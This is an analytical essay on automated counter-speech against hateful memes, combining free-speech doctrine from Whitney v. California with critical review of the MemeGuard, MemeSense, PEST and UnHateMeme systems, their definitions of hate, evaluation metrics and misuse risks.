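# Automated counter-speech against hateful memes: misuse and free-speech risks

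## Hateful memes, counter-speech and the reasons for automating it

Automated counter-speech is the use of AI to respond to hateful posts instead of deleting them. For memes, a system analyzes the picture and caption together, classifies the combination as hateful or not, and produces a reply under the post, a warning to the author, or a milder version of the meme. Civil-liberties lawyers have long held that the best answer to bad speech is more speech, and platforms have long used software to find hateful posts because people cannot read everything. Automated counter-speech combines these two ideas.

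### How a meme becomes hateful

A meme is an image, usually with a short text, that people copy, alter and share online. Most are jokes. Zhou and Chen (2020) write in *Multimodal Learning for Hateful Memes Detection* that some become hateful when picture and text combine. This combination makes them hard to judge.

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Facebook AI, gives a mild example. The words "love the way you smell today" are a compliment on their own, and a photograph of a skunk is harmless, but printing the words over the photograph creates an insult. The insult disappears if the skunk is replaced with roses, or if the caption is changed to "skunks have a very particular smell". Researchers call such content multimodal because its meaning depends on more than one medium at once.

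The skunk meme is mean but not hateful, because "you" could be anyone. A hateful meme attacks people for a characteristic such as race, religion, sex or disability, so the same caption would make the meme hateful if it were addressed to the members of a religion. Kiela and colleagues' definition includes comparing people to animals as a form of attack. People disagree about exactly where the boundary lies, and legal definitions differ from the platforms' definitions.

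The Facebook team also tested how well programs could identify hateful memes from the picture or the text alone. They assembled 10,000 memes and, where they could, paired each hateful one with a harmless near-copy that differed only in its picture or its words. Half the memes in the test set were hateful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A program given only the pictures scored about 53%, and one given only the text scored 63%. People with a few hours' training scored 85%. These scores are from 2020 and don't indicate what AI can do now. They also don't show how common multimodal hate is, because the researchers chose memes to defeat any program that used only the picture or only the text. They do show that a system has to interpret a meme rather than just search it for bad words.

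Lindekilde and Rasmussen (2022), who surveyed 814 Danish pupils aged 13 to 18 for *Had, humor og bystander-reaktioner* ("Hate, humour and bystander reactions"), point out that most people recognise hateful propaganda when it comes with a swastika or an Islamic State flag. The same message is harder to decode when it is presented as an apparently innocent joke. Bystanders, who see a hateful post but are neither its author nor its target, may then report it, or like it and pass it on.

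### Counter-speech and its strategies

Counter-speech responds directly to hateful or harmful speech and tries to undermine it without removing it. This definition follows that of the Dangerous Speech Project, a research group in Washington. *About Counterspeech* lists the group's definition alongside several competing ones. It is part of a toolkit from The Future of Free Speech, a project that the Danish think tank Justitia runs with Vanderbilt University. Because the response must be direct, a feminist essay that answers no particular post is a counter-narrative under this definition. Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, would count such an essay as counter-speech, along with education in general. Most definitions also allow rude replies, but the Mannerheim League for Child Welfare reserves the term for humane and empathetic expression.

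Many lists of counter-speech strategies are based on one that Susan Benesch and colleagues drew up in 2016 from exchanges on Twitter. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024), a review of 100 papers, describes how later researchers trimmed and extended that list, mostly in small ways. To illustrate the main strategies, suppose someone posts a photograph of a crowded bus on which every passenger wears the dress of one religious minority, with the caption "guess how many bought a ticket".

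| Strategy | A possible reply |
|---|---|
| Facts | "Inspectors checked this line last year. Fare-dodging was the same for everyone." |
| Pointing out a contradiction | "You posted last month about riding home for free." |
| Warning of consequences | "Your colleagues can see this account." |
| Denouncing | "This is a smear on a whole religion." |
| Empathy | "Paying when others don't is maddening. I expect the people in this photo think so too." |
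| Humour | "My aunt is on that bus. She carries exact change in four separate purses." |

In *The Role of AI in Counterspeech*, Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues (2026) also count messages of support for the people under attack as counter-speech, even if the messages don't address the attacker. The report came out of a workshop of researchers, counter-speech volunteers and people from the technology industry, and the Bavarian research institute bidt published it in May 2026. Obermaier and colleagues judge appeals to empathy, reason and shared norms to be effective at reducing hateful content, and consider punishing replies, such as insults and sarcasm, less effective.

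The strategies also differ in how much they pressure the author, which matters for free expression. A fact or a joke leaves the author of the bus meme as free as before. A warning such as "Your colleagues can see this account" is closer to pressure, and how much pressure depends on who sends it. It may be friendly advice from a stranger, but a platform that sends it through its own system can bring about the consequences it warns of.

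Whether a reply works also depends on who writes it. Chung and colleagues report research in which hateful posters were more likely to change their behaviour when the rebuke came from a member of their own group who had many followers. A program belongs to no group, unless its operator gives it a false identity. A counter-speaker may also be writing for someone other than the hateful poster, either to comfort the target or to reach undecided readers, whom campaigners call the movable middle. The reply can succeed with these audiences even if it has no effect on the poster.

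### "More speech, not enforced silence"

The free-speech argument for counter-speech usually starts with *Whitney v. California*, the 1927 case in which the Supreme Court upheld Anita Whitney's conviction. She had attended a meeting in Oakland to organise a branch of the Communist Party, and California convicted her under a law against knowingly joining an organisation that advocated crime or violence as a means of political change. Justice Louis Brandeis agreed with the result on narrow grounds: Whitney had not argued in the lower courts that her conduct posed no clear and present danger, and there was some testimony of a criminal conspiracy. Teaching American History's *Whitney v. California* remarks that his opinion, which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes joined, reads more like a dissent.

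The National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California* reprints Brandeis's argument that people need free thought and free speech to discover political truth. He argued that open discussion ordinarily protects a society well enough against harmful doctrines, and that suppression tends to make the problem worse because fear breeds repression and repression breeds hate. A state may therefore silence a speaker only when the harm it fears is serious and too close to leave time for discussion. In every other case, Brandeis wrote, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence". American lawyers call this the counterspeech doctrine, although Brandeis never used the word. The Court adopted his view in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), after which the government could generally restrict speech only if it was directed to causing immediate lawless action and likely to do so.

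Brandeis's opinion offers reasons both for and against automating replies. His remedy applies "if there be time" for discussion, and a meme can reach a very large audience before anyone has thought of an answer. A machine that replies within seconds makes up some of that time. But Brandeis also called public discussion a political duty and wrote that "the greatest menace to freedom is an inert people." It is hard to see how citizens perform that duty by leaving a program to argue for them.

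Brandeis was writing about punishment by the state, but his modern followers are at least as worried about deletion by companies. In an article on volunteer counter-speakers, Benjamin von Wyl summarises the views of Jacob Mchangama and Natalie Alkiviadou of The Future of Free Speech, who argue that "censorious content moderation" has often hurt dissidents. Their main example is YouTube, whose automated moderation deleted thousands of videos in which members of the Syrian opposition had documented the civil war. They also object to the European Union's principle that whatever is illegal offline should be illegal online. They say this would harm queer people in Hungary, which has an anti-LGBT law, and critics of religion in Spain. They conclude that counter-speech is the only way to combat hate online.

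The examples do not fully support that conclusion. They show that removal can go badly wrong, which is a good reason to prefer a remedy that leaves the post up, but they do not show that counter-speech can deal with incitement to imminent violence. Brandeis himself made an exception for emergencies. The Syrian case also raises a problem for automated counter-speech, because the software could not distinguish a record of atrocities from a celebration of them. If a system that writes replies made the same error, the video would stay online with a rebuke underneath it, which would still harm the person who filmed it, though far less than deletion.

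The opposing argument is that hate speech also silences people. Rieger and Haim (2026), in *Threat and Remedy*, cite studies in which even lawful hate speech made people less willing to take part in public discussion, so leaving everything up can also result in fewer people speaking. They share the worry about censorship, and hold that no democratic legal system can legitimately ban opinions as such. Counter-speech appeals to both camps because it needs no action from the police or the platform and can answer what Obermaier and colleagues call "awful but lawful content", the large body of hostile material that no court would order removed.

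### Why automate it

More speech can remedy hate speech only if people reply to it, and most don't. Obermaier and colleagues cite Schmid, Obermaier and Rieger's *Who cares?* (2024), in which 25% of Germans who had seen hate speech online had also intervened. The figure covers only one country, and because "intervened" is a broad word, the share who wrote a reply may well be lower. *Social Media Users' Motives for (Not) Engaging With Hate Speech* (Schmid, Kümpel and Rieger, 2024) cites a separate German survey from 2023, in which 76% of internet users had come across hate speech and only 40% of those had engaged with it in any way. The paper uses "engaging" to mean reading the post closely and thinking about it, which is much weaker than replying.

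*Too civil to care?*, an experiment with homophobic, racist and misogynist posts, notes that targets tend to take bystanders' silence for agreement. Silence also leaves the argument to people who enjoy arguing. *Everyday Activists*, by Hansen, Rasmussen and colleagues, compares people who post hostility with those who answer it, and finds that the two groups are similar in many ways and both very vocal.

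Some bystanders stay quiet because they do not notice the hate, especially when it comes as a joke. Others assume that one of the many other people who see the post will deal with it, or that the first reply has settled the matter. Many do not know what to say. Software could in principle help in each case, by pointing out the hateful post or suggesting a reply. But some people stay quiet deliberately. Schmid, Kümpel and Rieger surveyed 4,020 adult social media users in Germany and found that the wish to protect themselves and others from harm discourages people from engaging with hate speech. People may also ignore a hateful post to deny it attention. An automated reply overrides that choice, and Obermaier and colleagues warn that publicly flagging hate speech can spread it further.

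Chung and colleagues give two reasons for automating counter-speech: a good reply takes time and considerable expertise, and people who write replies day after day suffer from constant exposure to abuse. *Perceiving and Countering Hate* (2024) cites qualitative research in which encountering hate speech could have effects like those of a traumatic event, including fear, anger and even depression. Counter-speakers also become targets themselves, as opponents can insult them, report their accounts in bulk or use image generators to make dozens of mocking memes of them. There is no good count of how often this happens to counter-speakers in particular. The nearest parallel is HateAid's *Under attack and abandoned* (2025), a study of politically active people in Germany in which 58% reported hostility online.

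The volume of posts is another reason to automate counter-speech. Kiela and colleagues argued in 2020 that people could not inspect every post on the internet, so machines would have to find the harmful ones. Obermaier and colleagues make the same argument about replies, because volunteers cannot keep pace with the number of hostile posts. They divide counter-speech into four phases: noticing the post, deciding to act, writing the reply and dealing with what follows. AI could help with all four by identifying harmful posts, encouraging hesitant bystanders, drafting replies and filtering the abuse that comes back.

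Yet few of the people who recommend these tools want them to run alone. The Future of Free Speech has been developing an application in which a user uploads an offensive post and a language model drafts a reply in the user's voice, based on their values and writing samples. Its stated goal is "not to fully automate counterspeech". Obermaier and colleagues call for a "machine-in-the-loop", in which AI supports a human counter-speaker's judgement without replacing it. Rieger and Haim's reason for keeping humans involved is that AI can contribute facts and scale, but counter-speech gets its moral standing from human authenticity and agency.

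If a person has to choose each meme and approve each reply, the tool saves that person time, but the number of replies still depends on how many people are willing to take part, and most are not. Answering hateful memes as fast as people post them therefore requires automating some of those decisions.

Automating counter-speech changes the choice of target more than any other decision. The Future of Free Speech observes that volunteers decide for themselves which posts and authors to contradict, and their choices vary a great deal. Some answer racist jokes, while others refute government propaganda at real risk to themselves. If a volunteer misreads a meme, its author gets one unfair comment from a stranger and can argue back. An automated system that makes the same mistake will repeat it on every similar meme, and whoever runs the system decides which opinions draw a reply. This raises the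 question of whether counter-speech stays harmless to free expression when a machine chooses the targets and writes the replies.

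## How a system turns a meme into a reply

Research on hateful memes began with detection, and work on answering them is only a few years old. *Recent Advances in Online Hate Speech Moderation*, a 2024 survey by Hee, Sharma and colleagues, divides moderation into four tasks: finding hate speech, explaining why it is hateful, correcting unfair patterns in the detectors, and responding with counter-speech. A program that replies to memes usually has to find and explain the hate before answering it.

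### The common steps

The software first reads the bus meme's caption, "guess how many bought a ticket". Older systems use optical character recognition, which turns the letters in a picture into text that a program can process. Newer vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, can read the words directly. The model also describes the bus, the crowd and the clothing in the picture.

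Next the model compares the combination with a definition of hate and returns a label. If the label is "hateful", the system has flagged the meme, even if no one is notified. The model then gives a reason, for instance that the caption accuses a whole religion of dodging fares. Hee and colleagues value such explanations because they help people understand why a meme was flagged, but warn that large models also produce false, illogical or irrelevant ones.

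Many systems also look up similar cases. They keep a collection of memes with labels, and often with explanations and replies, and search it for the ones closest to the new meme. To do this, a model called an encoder turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. The program compares two lists, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

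The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For the bus meme, the closest matches would probably be other pictures of public transport or of the same dress. A photograph of the same passengers on their way to a wedding might well bring up the same matches, so hateful examples can guide how the system treats a harmless picture.

Finally, a language model writes what researchers call an intervention, a text meant to answer the meme or discourage people from posting it, and separate software delivers it. Each step depends on the ones before it, so if the model wrongly labels the wedding party as mockery, the explanation will support that label and the reply will repeat the mistake to the family.

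### Replying to a meme already labelled toxic

*MemeGuard* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2024) presented meme intervention as a new task and described one of the first systems for it. The system is now dated, since GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that wrote its best replies, is several generations behind current models. Its design is still relevant because it has no step for deciding whether a meme deserves an answer.

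The system sends five questions about each meme to a vision-language model that the team had adapted to memes. The model has to describe the meme in detail and identify the societal bias it conveys, the societal stereotype it conveys, the "toxicity and hate" it is spreading, and the claims it makes. The system never asks whether the meme is biased or hateful at all, so a model that answers the questions as written has to find a bias, a stereotype and some hate in every meme.

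The answers can wander from the subject, so a filter drops the sentences that have little to do with the meme. Jha and colleagues split each answer into sentences and compare every sentence with the image, using an encoder called ImageBind that handles both text and pictures:

$$ks_i'=\{\,s_j \mid s_j\in ks_i \ \text{and}\ \mathrm{sim}(enc(s_j),enc(M))>Th\,\}$$

Here $ks_i$ is the answer to one question, $s_j$ is a sentence in it, $M$ is the meme, $enc$ is the encoder and $Th$ is a threshold. The filtered answer, $ks_i'$, contains only the sentences whose similarity to the meme exceeds the threshold. The team tried thresholds between 0 and 1 and chose 0.5, which made the finished replies closest to human ones on an automatic score. The filter checks relevance but not truth, so a false sentence about the people on the bus could pass because it mentions people on a bus.

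The remaining sentences go into a prompt for a second model. The prompt opens with "This is a toxic meme with the description", adds the caption and the answers about bias, toxicity, claims and stereotypes, and ends with an instruction to write an intervention. MemeGuard has no step for withholding a reply. This did no visible harm in the experiments, because every test meme came from a collection of cyberbullying. The team took these memes from a larger dataset that also contained 2,632 memes labelled as harmless, but did not use the harmless ones, so the results don't show what MemeGuard would write about an ordinary joke.

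One published sample is a joke about girls named Naina whose eyes don't work. The name is also a Hindi word for vision. FLAN-T5, a small language model, ignored the opening of the prompt and replied that the meme contained no toxicity or hate. Jha and colleagues count this as a failure because the human annotator had read the joke as mockery of a physical disability. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the more fluent model, followed the prompt but warned against judging people by "appearance or accessories", which is not what the joke is about. A model that follows its prompt this closely would probably invent an offence when given a harmless meme.

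People rated the replies from 1 to 5. With the full MemeGuard process, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 3.97 for persuasiveness, while the human-written replies scored 4.46. The same model scored only 3.32 when given just the caption, so information about the picture helped. The model's grammar was nearly as good as the humans' (4.82 against 4.98), but its replies identified the stereotype less accurately (4.16 against 4.87).

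These ratings measure how persuasive a reply seemed to an evaluator. No meme's author read the replies, so the ratings don't show that anybody would have changed their mind. The comparison with humans is also less direct than it looks, because the human scores are averages of the ratings annotators gave one another while building the dataset, whereas three evaluators rated the machine's replies afterwards.

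The human replies were fairly formulaic too. Three computer science students wrote them, and each reply had two sentences. The first answered the meme, and the second, which the guidelines call "filler", made a general statement, such as that people should use respectful language. On average the filler was slightly longer than the answer. The students needed six to eight minutes for each meme and received eight rupees, or about ten US cents, for it.

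### Learning from examples

Later systems give the model examples of how to answer. *MEMESENSE* (Adak, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) is aimed particularly at memes that convey their message through the picture alone. A vision-language model first assigns the meme to some of 15 "commonsense" categories, including hate speech, vulgarity and inappropriate humour. The system then retrieves one, two or four example memes that share a category with the new meme or look like it, each with its own categories and a reference reply.

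Long prompts full of examples are slow to process, so Adak and colleagues build the effect of the examples into the model itself. A model of this kind passes its input through a stack of layers. MemeSense adds a learned list of numbers, called a cognitive shift vector, at every layer:

$$\mathcal{M}_{ivt}^{\ell}=\mathcal{M}^{\ell}+\alpha^{\ell}\cdot csv^{\ell}$$

$\mathcal{M}^{\ell}$ stands for layer $\ell$ of the original model, $csv^{\ell}$ for the shift vector at that layer, and $\alpha^{\ell}$ for a learned number that sets how strongly the vector acts. During training, the program adjusts the vectors and their strengths to make this total as small as possible:

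$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{od}+\gamma\cdot\mathcal{L}_{ivt}$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{od}$ measures how far the altered model's output without examples differs from the original model's output with them. The term $\mathcal{L}_{ivt}$ grows when the altered model makes the reference reply less likely. The team set $\gamma$ to 0.5, which halves the weight of $\mathcal{L}_{ivt}$. After training, the model behaves roughly as if it had been given the examples, but nobody can trace a particular reply to one example because the vector mixes them all together.

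The examples came from a set of 484 memes that the team had collected from public social media pages and groups, and that two students had both judged harmful. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the reference replies. Adak and colleagues scored the system by how similar in meaning its replies were to the reference replies, again by turning both into lists of numbers and comparing them. MemeSense scored 0.78 on memes with text and 0.71 on memes without. The team's reconstruction of MemeGuard, which used different models and a looser filter, scored 0.39 and 0.35.

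MemeSense scored only 0.31 on the cyberbullying memes from the MemeGuard project, for which students had written the reference replies, compared with 0.78 on its own data. Some of that drop may come from captions that mix Hindi and English. But MemeSense was trained on GPT-4o's replies, and the tests on its own data gave higher scores to replies that sounded like GPT-4o, so a good part of the 0.78 probably reflects similarity in style.

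In another experiment that supports this, the team gave the system randomly chosen categories instead of the right ones, and similarity on memes with text fell only to 0.69. This may be because nearly all the sample replies follow one pattern, in which the meme "should not be posted publicly due to its" vulgar, insensitive or suggestive content. A reply that follows the pattern but gives the wrong reason is still very similar to the reference.

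A small change of wording can also matter more than its effect on the score. One test meme is a crude visual joke about a man grilling a penis-shaped hot dog, and it attacks nobody. The reference reply recommends restricting the meme "in certain contexts", particularly in public or professional settings. MemeSense's reply keeps most of the vocabulary but drops the qualification, and recommends restricting this lawful joke "from public posting" altogether.

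Adak and colleagues also examined 51 test memes without text and found six that MemeSense had wrongly classified as safe. In five of the six, the error came from the step that assigns categories, which supports the worry that early mistakes carry through to the reply. The test set contained only harmful memes, so this analysis could not find harmless memes that the system had wrongly flagged as harmful.

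Rizwan, Swain and colleagues (2026) object in *See, Explain, and Intervene* that earlier systems were tested on explaining and answering memes already known to be hateful, while a real platform has to work out whether a meme is hateful at the same time. Their system, PEST, handles classification, explanation and intervention together.

PEST uses small helper models to prepare examples for a larger one. Each helper has three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), few enough to train on modest equipment. For each new meme, PEST finds the two, four or eight most similar memes in a labelled collection. The helpers write a caption and an explanation for each of these and, if the meme is hateful, an intervention. The larger model then receives these examples, a definition of hate and the new meme. It returns a label and an explanation of about 30 words. Unlike MemeGuard, which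 always wrote an intervention, PEST adds one of similar length only if it has labelled the meme hateful.

The helper that writes interventions learned from just 299 MemeSense items, many of them vulgar rather than hateful. It therefore imitates GPT-4o's way of answering those memes, and its interventions go into the examples that shape replies to any meme the system flags.

The examples given to a model affect how similar its replies are to reference replies written by people. For these tests, six researchers wrote new reference replies, following the guidelines of the MemeGuard and MemeSense projects. On the Facebook team's memes from 2020, the open model InternVL3 reached a similarity of 0.58 with two examples and 0.78 with eight. GPT-4o classified the memes better but reached a similarity of only 0.56 with eight examples. On a second set of memes, which were misogynist, the open model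 Pixtral scored 0.85 and GPT-4o scored 0.69.

InternVL3 scored higher than GPT-4o because its sterner style matched the references, but its replies were not necessarily better. Rizwan and colleagues compared the two models' vocabularies and found that GPT-4o favoured words such as "promote" and "understanding", while InternVL3 favoured "restricted", "inappropriate" and "offend". They did not ask posters which kind of reply they would rather listen to.

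### Replacing part of the meme

*Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (Van and Wu, 2025) presents UnHateMeme, a system that changes the meme itself. It uses GPT-4o to identify whether the hate lies in the picture, the text, both, or only their combination, then replaces the part responsible. If the hate comes from the combination, changing either the picture or the text is enough.

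To replace a meme's caption, GPT-4o receives the meme and writes a new caption in a similar tone. To replace the picture, GPT-4o describes an image that would suit the caption, a second model finds the four closest matches in a collection of harmless photographs, and GPT-4o picks the one that makes the meme most positive and funny. Other software erases the old lettering from the picture. As in MemeGuard, the meme has already been judged hateful before these steps begin, and the prompts for them contain the sentence "The provided meme is considered hateful."

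Van and Wu tried this on 490 hateful memes from the Facebook set. GPT-4o attributed the hate in 141 of them to the combination of picture and text, so Van and Wu rewrote each of these twice, once with a new picture and once with a new caption, which brought the total to 631 results. Seven experts from AI and the social sciences evaluated the results, with at least three voting on each. They judged 88.4% non-hateful, but only 68.8% both non-hateful and coherent, meaning that the picture and the text made sense together. Replacing the picture or the text at random met both criteria just 41.8% of the time, so finding the source of the hate first helps.

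Van and Wu wanted to stay as faithful to the original meme as possible, but they asked the experts only about hatefulness and coherence, not whether the new meme still expressed what the original's author meant. They reject a crude method that would put "It's a rainy day!" on an unrelated picture, because the words would not fit. The same caption on a photograph of rain would meet both of their criteria, whatever the original meme had been about.

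In one of Van and Wu's published examples, the original meme put a hateful caption, ending in a question, on a view of Paris. GPT-4o replaced the caption with a question about improving security in the city, which Van and Wu describe as a positive message that safety measures matter worldwide. The old caption may also have been about danger, but the new one expresses a different opinion. A platform that published it under the meme author's name would be attributing to that person an opinion about public safety that GPT-4o generated.

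Hee and colleagues count an earlier version of this work as counter-speech. That stretches the term, because if a rewritten meme replaces the original, readers see no disagreement and have nothing to argue with.

### What each form leaves to the author

All four papers describe how a system produces a text or an image, but none describes the software that would show it to a user. How much choice the author keeps depends on that software. None of the papers reports a trial on a live platform either, although Rizwan and colleagues see "strong potential for deployment in real-world production scenarios".

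When a system replies publicly to the bus meme, the meme stays online unchanged with the reply underneath. Its author can respond, ignore the reply or take the meme down. But the author loses some control over how others see the meme, because readers now see it together with an accusation. If the meme was flagged by mistake, that public accusation is false.

Rizwan and colleagues intend PEST to warn authors before they post a meme, when nobody else has seen it. A mistaken warning is then only a private annoyance, provided that the author can dismiss it and post anyway. Otherwise, the system is banning the meme and explaining why. MemeSense's stock phrase, that a meme should not be posted publicly, could be used in either case. Private warnings are also hard for outsiders to check, because if someone gives up on a lawful joke after a warning, there is no public trace of the joke or the error.

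A rewrite can also be offered as a suggestion. Van and Wu hope to help people whose memes are hateful by accident, and someone who had missed an insulting double meaning might be glad of another version. If the platform publishes the new version in place of the old one, the author loses the original and is left with a statement they may have to disown. Deletion doesn't attribute a new statement to the author. UnHateMeme produces the most cheerful output of the four systems, but it would leave authors the least choice if platforms used it to replace memes.

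### A good reply to the wrong meme

Suppose someone posts the photograph of the bus with the caption "off to my cousin's wedding". A system flags it and replies that mocking people for their faith is hurtful and that everyone deserves respect. The reply is grammatical, polite and close to what a student annotator would write under the hateful version, but here it insults the family. The usual scores would miss this problem because they measure the wording of a reply on the assumption that the meme called for one.

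In the MemeGuard ratings, the top mark for adequacy went to replies that "accurately reflect the implicit stereotypes", and the scale had no place for a meme without a stereotype. Tests of tone have a similar gap, because a false accusation of racism can be worded very kindly. Rizwan and colleagues ran PEST's replies through a program that sorts text into positive, neutral and negative, and found GPT-4o's replies more positive than those of the two open models.

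A high rating for argument quality doesn't mean that a reply resembles what a person would write. Adak and colleagues used a program to rate the quality of the arguments in MemeSense's replies. Of the three test sets, the replies to the MemeGuard memes got the highest rating, 0.79, although they least resembled the replies people had written.

PEST's similarity scores probably exclude replies to harmless memes flagged by mistake, since those memes have no reference reply to compare with. GPT-4o's score on the Facebook memes is based on 409 replies, fewer than the 485 hateful memes in the test set, as one would expect if the researchers scored only replies to hateful memes.

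Rizwan and colleagues looked at mistaken flags in another analysis, which measured how closely the system's explanation matched its reply. They tested three models on two sets of memes, and in five of the six combinations the match was closer when the flag was wrong. They suggest that the model tries harder to justify its mistakes, but the results don't show that. When two annotators scored a sample instead, they found only small differences, and for InternVL3 their average score was slightly higher when the flag was right. By either method, a moderator who sees a close match learns almost nothing about whether the meme was hateful.

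To find out how often replies are deserved, researchers would have to run a complete system on ordinary memes, most of them harmless, and have people check each meme the system replied to.

### What the researchers say about misuse

The four teams differ considerably in how much they discuss these risks. Van and Wu present rewriting as a constructive way to address "human mistakes or malicious intentions". In their ethics statement, they mention unknown safety and privacy threats from generative AI in general and say they warned the evaluators about offensive content. They do not discuss free expression, although theirs is the only one of the four systems that alters what people have said.

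Rizwan and colleagues discuss privacy and copyright, but neither version of their paper covers misuse or free speech. This is surprising because they recommend their system for real platforms. One of them, Animesh Mukherjee, also worked on MemeSense. In the MemeSense paper, Adak and colleagues warn that automated tools can moderate too much and limit free expression, especially when they misread satire or cultural references. They add that judgements of harm may reflect the annotators' culture and opinions. They want people to use MemeSense as a supplementary tool, not a final arbiter, which is hard to reconcile with how definitive its replies sound.

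Jha and colleagues give the earliest and fullest warning about misuse, in an appendix headed "Misuse Potential". They warn that people could use interventions to suppress free speech, or to target individuals and groups for personal or ideological reasons. They add that users may not be able to find out why a system flagged or removed their post, and that vague or overly broad criteria could silence people whose views are controversial but lawful. They propose legal rules that define hate speech, and human intervention to keep moderation fair. But their own system, MemeGuard, has no step at which a person checks the reply, and it calls the meme toxic without first applying any definition of the word.

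## How the systems define hate

MemeGuard treats every meme it receives as toxic, but a system that selects which memes to answer needs a rule for what counts as hateful. That rule is usually spread across the prompt the model receives with each meme, the guidelines annotators followed when they labelled the data, and the training examples, where it is implicit. A model trained on memes that two students found objectionable learns to flag similar ones, even if the written definition doesn't cover them.

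### Facebook's definition and its copies

Most of the written definitions derive from the one Facebook AI published in 2020 with its dataset of 10,000 memes. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) quotes it in full. It describes hate as "a direct or indirect attack on people based on characteristics". The characteristics listed are race, ethnicity, nationality, immigration status, religion, caste, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, and illness or disability. An attack means violent or dehumanising speech, a statement of inferiority, or a call for exclusion or segregation. Mocking a hate crime also counts.

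The list of characteristics is fairly clear, but the description of an attack leaves a lot to judgement. Read literally, the definition covers a joke that men can never find anything in the fridge, because the joke states inferiority based on sex, though few people would call it hate. "Indirect" has to cover irony and innuendo, which many memes depend on, and the definition sets no limit on how loosely a reader may infer a hidden meaning.

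Van and Wu adapted this definition for UnHateMeme's prompt, and most of their changes loosen it. Facebook's text defines an attack, while the prompt only lists what the definition "includes", so other kinds of attack may count too. The prompt drops the explanation that dehumanising people means comparing them to non-human things. It also moves "mocking hate crime" into the list of characteristics, where it makes no sense, and adds "evoking pain from historical figures". That phrase could cover memes that ridicule a dictator or mourn his victims, as well as memes that celebrate him.

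The prompt also has a rule that a meme is hateful if either its picture or its text is hateful on its own. Taken literally, this means a meme would count as hateful if it printed a racist slogan over a picture mocking that slogan. A counter-speaker who posted it could then receive a reply meant for people who believe the slogan.

One of Van and Wu's published successes depends heavily on the word "indirect". The meme shows a dog with an exaggerated expression and the caption "Bruce Jenner's cat". Caitlyn Jenner is a transgender woman who was called Bruce before her transition. GPT-4o's explanation was that the joke "indirectly mocks gender identity", and it put the probability of hate at 0.7. That may well be the right answer, but neither definition lists mocking a person as a form of attack. The answer requires either treating the joke as dehumanising or reading the word "includes" to allow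 forms of attack that aren't listed.

*PEST* (Rizwan, Swain and colleagues, 2026), the later version of their paper, keeps Facebook's wording for hateful memes but defines a non-hateful meme as one that is not hateful "and follows social norms". A crude joke that attacks nobody fits neither definition, yet the prompt allows only those two answers. For the second set of memes, the paper uses a definition of misogyny that covers any offensive or sexist scene aimed at women, "weak or strong, implicitly or explicitly", including stereotypes, so a mild cliché about women and shoes would probably count as misogynistic.

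*AHA-MEMES* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026), a collection of Arabic memes, uses Facebook's list of characteristics but adds two exceptions. Attacks on groups that promote or commit hate, such as terrorist organisations, don't count as hateful, and neither does rude or insulting content without a protected target. Both exceptions protect speech that a broader definition might catch. Mocking is still the most common form of attack in the collection; annotators found it in 1,007 of the 1,850 hateful memes. One published example is a doctored portrait that mocks a woman's appearance, and the definition doesn't settle whether it attacks her for being a woman or is just unkind.

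### From hate to bad taste

In MemeSense, the scope widens through the training examples. Each of its 484 memes carries up to five labels from a list of 15, and GPT-4o assigned them using short descriptions in its prompt. Some of the labels are:

| Label | Memes | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Humor appropriateness | 251 | Jokes that mock, belittle or distort serious topics |
| Vulgarity | 135 | Obscene language, unsuitable tone, innuendo |
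| Sexual content | 105 | Nudity and suggestive material |
| Misogyny | 51 | Sexism and demeaning treatment of women |
| Hate speech | 23 | Insults, harassment or offensive content aimed at anyone |
| Religious sensitivity | 14 | Disrespect for beliefs, symbols or religious history |

Just over half of the memes have the "humor appropriateness" label, which marks inappropriate humour, and fewer than 5% have the hate speech label. Hate speech, misogyny, stereotyping, cultural sensitivity and religious sensitivity together cover at most 180 memes, or 37%, since some memes may have more than one of these labels. This count leaves out body shaming, which mixes jokes about weight with jokes about disability. The hate speech label is broader than Facebook's definition because it requires no protected characteristic, so an insult to a senator would count. Political satire could easily fall under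 "humor appropriateness" because satirists mock serious topics.

The mix partly reflects where the memes came from. Adak and colleagues started with 785 memes, from sources that included adult meme pages and a website's collection of penis jokes, and kept only those that both undergraduate annotators judged harmful. This filtering makes the labels look more certain than they are, because the data used to train a model then leaves out every meme the two students disagreed on.

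The prompt for GPT-4o's reference replies told the model to prevent the posting of harmful, vulgar or "otherwise inappropriate content", and to justify why an inappropriate meme should stay off public platforms. Two people with experience of moderating memes reviewed 40% of its answers and agreed with 96% of those. Their agreement is limited evidence that the answers were right, since it is easier to accept an answer already on the page than to reach the same one independently.

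Adak and colleagues set out to moderate harmful memes in general, and a platform may have good reasons to keep penis jokes off its pages. But the same examples become a problem when another system uses them to answer hate, and PEST's intervention helper learned from some of them. An experiment by Rizwan and colleagues indicates how much this helper affects the interventions. The similarity between GPT-4o's interventions and the human references fell by 28% when they kept only the captioning helper, but by 3% when they kept only the intervention helper. Classification barely changed in either case.

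MemeSense's standards therefore influence what PEST writes much more than which memes it flags. When PEST flags someone's meme as an attack on a religion, its reply may call the meme "inappropriate", which is a different complaint and harder to answer.

### "A real man loads the dishwasher"

One meme in the MemeGuard paper is captioned "a real man loads the dishwasher every night!!" Jha and colleagues show eight machine-generated replies to it, four from each of two language models, which received different amounts of information about the picture.

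With only the caption, FLAN-T5 generated housekeeping advice that loading the dishwasher daily "maintains cleanliness" but people should consider their circumstances. With a general description of the picture, its output described the meme as light-hearted and playful. The researchers then added answers from their own vision-language model, which they had prompted for the bias and hate the meme conveyed. This time, FLAN-T5 generated an accusation that the meme spread the idea that men aren't interested in chores and leave them to women. With the full MemeGuard process, it generated an objection to stereotypes about men.

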